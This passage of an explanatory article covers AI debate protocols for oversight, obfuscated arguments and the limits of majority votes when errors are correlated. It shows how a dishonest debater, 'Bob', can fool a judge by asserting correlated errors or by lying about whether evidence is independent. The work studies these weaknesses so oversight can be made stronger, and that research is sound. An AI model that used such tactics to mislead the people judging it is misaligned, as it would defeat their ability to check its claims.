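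Under the 2025 definition, Bob counts as nearly right only if he gives each reading at least a 90% chance of being correct, regardless of which earlier readings he assumes are correct. The chance that three or more are wrong is then at most 0.86%, well below the 5% limit, so the majority vote counts as stable.

Now suppose Bob says that all five readings are correct with probability 90% and all five are wrong with probability 10%. He still gives each reading a 90% chance of being correct, but he gives the majority only a 90% chance too. His error on the claim is therefore 10 points, twice the limit.

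The 2025 definition doesn't cover this Bob. If one reading is wrong, the next is certainly correct, but he gives it no chance. Each of his marginal probabilities is wrong by only 10 points, but this conditional probability is wrong by 100. He therefore doesn't count as nearly right, and the definition places no limit on his error about the claim.

He can do more damage by making only a bare majority of the readings wrong. If he says that in one case out of six exactly three of the five readings, chosen at random, are wrong, each reading still has a 90% chance of being right, but the chance that the majority is right falls to 83%.

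Over several rounds, Bob could use this to give a true claim a probability of 0%. When Alice splits the claim into five true subclaims, he says that exactly three of them, chosen at random, are always false, so each gets 40%. When she splits one of those into five more, he says that a random three are false 60% of the time, so each gets 64%. After five such rounds, he gives each leaf 92%. His error has fallen from 100 points on the original claim to 8 points on the leaf, and all his statements are consistent with each other.

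Brown-Cohen and colleagues also changed the probability at which the debate continues. In the 2025 version, Bob gave his conditional probabilities one at a time as the answers were drawn, and the debate continued at the chosen subclaim's conditional probability given the earlier answers. Under that rule, Alice would sometimes have caught the Bob who makes his errors together, because some draws would have led him to state a very wrong conditional probability.

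However, the same rule would have punished an honest Bob in the factoring example. Suppose the draw makes the first nine subclaims true. Bob's correct joint estimate then gives the tenth a conditional probability of 0%. But the draw is only a sample from his beliefs, so the actual tenth subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true, and Alice can gain 0.9 on average by saying "too low". If the draw puts the flaw among the first nine, Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is 100%, and she can gain 0.1 on average by saying "too high". By always picking the tenth subclaim, she would gain

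0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

on average from a Bob who had made no mistake. If the debate continues at the marginal probability of 90%, she gains nothing. The marginal rule protects Bob, but it leaves Alice with only marginal errors to challenge, so the definition of stability has to be about marginal errors too.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The number ρ in the 2026 definition equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that computer scientists already used. If every subclaim starts with its correct answer, a block is any set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Each block gets a weight of zero or more, and for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under these limits.

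A dishonest Bob can turn these weights into a joint distribution. For each block, he says that exactly the subclaims in it have the wrong answer, with probability ε times the block's weight. Each of his marginal probabilities is then wrong by at most ε, and his probability for the conclusion is wrong by ρ × ε. He can't do better with any other distribution, because dividing its probabilities by ε would give a set of weights with a larger total. (This assumes that ρ × ε is at most 1.)

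If the conclusion needs all q subclaims and all of them are true, each subclaim is its own block. Each can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is q. With ten subclaims and an error of 10 percentage points on each, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and move the conclusion's probability from 100% to 0%, which is again the Boole–Fréchet lower bound.

A majority vote is much less sensitive. Suppose eight of 12 subclaims are true. Two of the eight would have to be false for the majority to be lost. If Bob is wrong by one percentage point on each of the eight, he asserts 0.08 false answers on average. He needs two at once to change the result, so he can change it in at most 4% of cases, and the sensitivity is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the example of a majority vote with two thirds of the subclaims true.

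| Rule and correct answers | Errors needed to change the conclusion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All of q subclaims needed, all true | 1 of q | q |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| Majority of 12, 8 true | 2 of the 8 | 4 |
| Majority of 5, all true | 3 of 5 | 1.67 |
| Any one of q enough, all true | all q | 1 |

The vote with 50 of 99 true comes from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their example, Alice claims that most published papers on a subject support a statistical assumption. If she counts 50 papers in favour and 49 against, a single mistaken paper would overturn her conclusion. Li and colleagues argue that judges should be suspicious of arguments that depend so delicately on fuzzy human judgments.

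Sensitivity multiplies over several rounds. If Alice splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but the total is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the same as if she had listed all the steps at once. Five rounds of majority votes, each with a sensitivity of 4, also give 4⁵, or 1,024, but they can cover far more evidence, about 250,000 leaves if each split has 12 subclaims.

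### Honest arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose a ten-step argument is entirely correct, and Bob dishonestly says that exactly one step is false. He gives the conclusion 0% and each step 90%, and these estimates are consistent with each other. Alice can only pick a step, say its estimate is too low, and collect 0.1. With a thousand steps she would collect 0.001, although Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion. An honest Bob would say the same things about an obfuscated argument.

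A designer can make the protocol accept more sensitive arguments by having the rewards grow faster from round to round, but this shrinks the reward an honest Alice is guaranteed. For any growth rate, arguments beyond a certain length are too sensitive to be accepted. The protocol therefore rejects many long proofs, calculations and plans in which every step has to work, even if they are right.

The stability requirement also rules out an honest thousand-step argument whose steps all rely on one well-tested method, because the argument must be stable under any dependence Bob might assert, including a false claim that exactly one step is wrong. Alice would do better to restate the argument with "the method works" as its main subclaim and support that subclaim with many separate tests.

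Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar change for software. Bob often can't find a bug in a large program, but he may be able to tell where bugs are likely. Alice then has to supply enough tests that the program probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them. The 2025 version includes a theorem that stable arguments like this are possible when there is enough independent evidence.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of the 2025 version, but wrote in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post that the result shouldn't change many minds about how serious the problem is. Barnes also called the title, "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate", a bit misleading, and thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in Barnes's 2020 post with Christiano. That post had asked how to tell a class of honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can always stay safe by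 ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and added that most later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, questioned Barnes's conclusion. He suggested that many people who knew of the problem might not have realized that it only had to limit which true answers debate could reward, and that the paper should be significant news to them. Barnes replied that this had been the problem all along.

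When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving had similarly said that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. Barnes noted that this requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps.

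The 2026 definition is more tolerant here because it allows ρ to be greater than 1. A conclusion that needs four true subclaims has the same sensitivity as the two-thirds majority. But sensitivities multiply, so Barnes's objection still applies to long arguments.

Barnes thought debate might still succeed, for example if obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for anything they know. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the 2019 physics experiments could perhaps have made more use of independent lines of evidence.

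The other is a protocol that recognizes when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. A mathematician may be able to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even if its full proof is long, but nobody can quickly tell whether a given range contains a factor of a large number. A judge that could distinguish these situations could trust some long arguments that the stability requirement excludes.

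Pfau proposed measuring how often stable arguments exist. In the proposed test, the debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue over whether the proof uses some other theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. The dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

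### Debate without stated probabilities

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol in which nobody states a probability. It applies to the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits the claim and says whether each subclaim is true or false. Bob can then either show that her split is more sensitive than a fixed limit ρ, in which case she loses immediately, or draw one subclaim at random for the next round.

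If Alice's answer to the claim is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a block, because correcting them would reverse her conclusion. Bob doesn't know which block it is, so he gives each subclaim a weight such that every possible block has a total weight of at least 1 and the overall total is as small as possible. By a standard theorem, this smallest total equals the fractional block sensitivity. If he draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that Alice answered wrongly.

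In the example of the published papers, suppose Alice says that two thirds of them support her. If most in fact don't, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in her favour. If Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support her.

His chance doesn't depend on how Alice's errors are related, because the weights cover every block. He has to understand the rule connecting the subclaims to the claim, but he doesn't need to estimate how likely the subclaims are or how they depend on each other.

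Over d rounds, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and three rounds, this lower bound is 1 in 64. If the designer repeats the debate about 190 times, Bob will catch a wrong answer at least once with probability 95%. With 99 papers in each split, checking every leaf would require about 970,000 checks.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. This makes honest play easier to justify than in prover-estimator debate, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob's best reply may depend on it in complicated ways. Li and colleagues' protocol also guarantees honesty on each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees it only on average over many questions.

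It doesn't accept more arguments, though, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do so with only a few questions to the judge if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf has a different question. To be right with probability 1 − δ, a checker must then ask the judge at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions, even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see the whole argument. For the 1,024-step proof, being right 90% of the time takes at least 819 questions.

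This result supports Barnes's point about arguments in which every step is necessary. A better protocol would have to use something about the judge or the subject that the black-box model omits. Mathematicians can check some very long computations by exploiting their algebraic structure, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgment has structure that could be used this way. They leave open whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

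### An experiment with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as both prover and estimator. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to continue with. GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the final subclaim by checking it several times and taking a majority vote.

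Guan and Hou started the prover and the estimator from the same model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and later repeated the training with models of three and eight billion. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates, using the Brier score of each subclaim separately. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, using reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers and for raising subclaims that the estimator got wrong.

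Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's Brier score varied less than it did without training but didn't improve steadily, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. With the larger models, the estimator's scores still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed close to zero. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

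A sample debate shows part of the problem. The prover's subclaim didn't represent the original claim well, and the next subclaim wasn't directly related to that subclaim. The estimator assigned probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn from gradients, not merely a lack of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this. When subclaims have little to do with the claim they should support, neither role has anything useful to learn, and far more capable models might not produce such subclaims. Guan and Hou themselves list model size, computing power and noisy verdicts from the judge among the study's limitations.

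The experiment also doesn't test whether an estimator can describe dependence, because separate Brier scores don't reward that. In the ten-part factoring argument, the estimator would get the best expected score by giving each subclaim 90%. If the system then treated the subclaims as independent, Alice could collect 0.35 under the actual protocol.

The prover's reward didn't test dependence either. Guan and Hou say it came from the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. They don't mention a reward for finding an inconsistency between the estimator's joint estimate and its earlier probability for the claim, though that reward is what makes dependence matter in the protocol. They also kept the debates short and included no arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw.

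For later work, they recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and then training the prover and estimator together. Tests with long arguments and hidden flaws would come last. Their plan still scores the estimator on each subclaim separately, so it would need another stage that scores its estimates of the probability that several subclaims are all true.

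## Independent evidence as a safeguard

An honest debater whose argument needs every step could try to make each step secure enough that small errors don't matter. For example, Alice could give five reasons for each step instead of one, so that the step stands if at least three hold. If each reason is 99% reliable and they fail independently, at least three fail in about one case in 100,000. Ten such steps all hold 99.99% of the time, compared with 90% if each step depends on a single reason.

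In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea to show when stable arguments exist. They call a question s-supported if, for every human judgement in the argument, there are s other questions whose answers each indicate the correct judgement. Each answer must be right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n) whatever the other answers are, where n is the length of the original question in bits and ε is the error the protocol tolerates. The five water laboratories that share a supplier would fail this condition, because once four readings are wrong, the fifth is almost certainly wrong too.

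Their Theorem 8.3 turns an s-supported question into one with a stable argument if s is large enough. The construction adapts John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Alice replaces each judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. She then combines these results as the original argument did, repeats each combination several times with fresh evidence, and takes a majority of the repeats, continuing level by level up to the main claim. The evidence needed for each original judgement multiplies at every level, so five-way votes over four levels need 5⁴, or 625, pieces. If Bob's conditional probabilities are then all within ε of the truth, his probability for each claim is within ε/2 of the truth.

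The 2026 version no longer contains this theorem. Its proof relies on a limit to Bob's conditional errors, but the corrected definition of stability limits only his marginal errors. Suppose Alice's argument has ten correct steps, each backed by five correct pieces of evidence, and Bob gives every piece a 99% probability of being correct. He can say that three of the five pieces behind a step fail together in 1.67% of cases, and that this never happens to two steps at once. He then gives her conclusion a probability of 83%. With one piece per step, the lowest probability he could give it is 90%, so the votes make her argument less stable under the corrected definition.

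Bob is lying here about evidence that really is independent. A judge with other reasons to believe it is independent could overrule him, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that nobody can establish s-supportedness by questioning the judge. The definition concerns how mistakes would vary across many equally plausible judges, and questioning one judge gives only a single sample from that distribution. If that judge gives five answers that agree, they could be separate confirmations or could all reflect the same prejudice.

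A mistake about independence is also more dangerous than an unstable argument, because an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice. Once votes replace the original judgements, the debaters argue about what most of the evidence shows. If most of it supports the wrong answer, the protocol rewards Alice for giving that answer.

### Majority votes with connected errors

Suppose five sources are each right 80% of the time and the judge follows the majority. On average one source in the five is wrong, and the majority's accuracy depends on how those errors fall:

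| How the five sources fail | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is wrong every time | 100% |
| Independently | 94% |
| All five together, in 20% of cases | 80% |
| Exactly three together, in 33% of cases | 67% |

The last row is the worst case for five sources, and larger groups can do slightly worse. A majority is wrong only when at least half the sources are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the average source's. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the same bound. If each source is right 80% of the time, the majority is therefore only guaranteed to be right 60% of the time, however many sources there are. A judge who knew nothing about dependence between the sources would get a better guarantee by trusting just one.

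Statisticians often summarize dependence by asking how many independent votes a group of connected ones is worth. Suppose n sources are each right with probability p, and any two have correlation r. The variance of the number that are right is

n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) r p(1 − p) = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

The first term comes from the individual sources and the second from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction that are right. For m independent sources, that variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

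m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of votes. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so a correlation of just 0.01 caps it at 100. At that correlation, 100 sources are worth about 50 independent ones and 1,000 are worth about 91. Such a small correlation is easy to miss. If each source is right 99% of the time, it raises the rate at which two given sources are both wrong from one in 10,000 cases to about one in 5,000.

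The effective number measures how much the vote count varies, not how often the majority is right. When exactly three of the five sources fail at a time, the correlation is 0.375 and the effective number is two. When all five fail together, the effective number is one, yet the majority is right more often. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the majority's accuracy from the effective number, which gives 86% for the three-at-a-time case, when the true figure is 67%.

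The effective number can also be too pessimistic. Suppose every source is certain to be right on half of all questions and has a 60% chance on the other half, with independent errors on any given question. The correlation is 0.25, so the effective number never exceeds four, but the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right. Now suppose the hard questions make up a third of the total and each source has only a 40% chance on them. The sources are still right 80% of the time on average, but the majority of a large panel is wrong on nearly every hard question. The judge therefore needs to know on what share of questions the typical source is more likely to be wrong than right.

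*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a model in which difficulty varies smoothly, so there are always some questions of this kind. Each source has a hidden score that is partly shared with the others, and it errs when its score is too low. If each source is right 80% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the majority is still wrong about 6% of the time, even with an unlimited number of sources.

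### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried to rely on independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

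Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 then ran on the same million random cases.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet Knight and Leveson recorded 1,255 cases in which two or more programs failed, including two in which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 126 cases with two or more failures.

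The programmers had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all occurred at both universities.

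Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) later reported a similar result with AI coding agents given the original specification. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

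Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times because at least two members were wrong on the same cases.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 contest problems. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time on average, and a majority of five did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from one model, the share was 24%. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

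### Mistakes that language models share

AI debates will probably draw much of their evidence from language models, which often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

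Some of this agreement arises because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, but it still misleads a judge who counts votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but a vote couldn't identify which model was right.

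Other researchers have measured correlations directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

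| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

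The correlations aren't always high. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 as forecasters in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The model versions and scoring differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a judge can't assume that models that are independent on one kind of question will be independent on another.

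### Grounds for accepting independence

Direct measurement can rarely show whether very reliable sources are independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Suppose two sources are each wrong once in 1,000 cases. If they are independent, they are both wrong once in a million cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate of joint failure is no higher than that, a judge would need about three million cases with known answers and no joint failure.

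Separate data is weaker grounds for assuming independence than it looks, because it rules out only the causes of correlation that come with the data. Five laboratories can test different water samples and still use the same faulty reference solution. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, but the difficulty of the problem led them to the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40).

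Separate methods are better evidence, but they don't guarantee independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well a compression program exploited patterns common to their answers. They also measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on other tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167, while the most different averaged 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance.

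A judge may also have to give up accuracy to get variety. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small ones were right 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

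The strongest reason to treat errors as independent is knowing what causes them, especially when the judge controls the cause. For example, each run of the Miller–Rabin test, a fast test for composite numbers, uses a randomly chosen number. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the choices fail to show that it is composite. If the judge supplies 20 independent random choices, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in a trillion. Because the judge makes the random draws, nobody has to rely on Alice's claim that they are independent. A bug in the program would still affect all 20 runs.

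Most evidence has no such proof, but a judge can sometimes remove a shared cause instead of asking whether one exists. In the water example, the judge could send each laboratory a reference solution from a different supplier. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers already do this: they look for faults that would disable several parts at once and change the design to prevent them. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

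Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a further debate about how the evidence is connected, but leave open how the judge would decide it. This could work well if Bob knows of a shared cause, because he can name the supplier and the judge can check the invoices. Alice has a harder task. To prove independence, she must rule out every possible shared cause, including suppliers, textbooks and training data, so her case is another argument in which every step has to hold. If she supports each step with several pieces of evidence, the judge has to ask whether those are independent too. If neither debater knows of the shared cause, Bob can only say that there might be one, which is true of almost any evidence.

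The judge doesn't always need to be certain that sources are independent. Suppose a hundred-step argument has five sources for each step, and each source is right 99% of the time. For each step, the judge is 90% sure that the sources are independent and thinks that otherwise they all fail together. The majority is then wrong about 0.1% of the time, nearly all of it from the 10% doubt about independence. Adding up this error probability over all hundred steps gives the argument at least a 90% chance of holding, however the steps depend on each other. With one source per step, the same calculation guarantees nothing. If the alternative to independence is that exactly three sources fail at a time, the judge needs to be about 94% sure of independence for the same guarantee. But to claim that a majority is wrong only once in 50,000 cases, the judge would have to be 99.9% sure that its five sources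 are independent.
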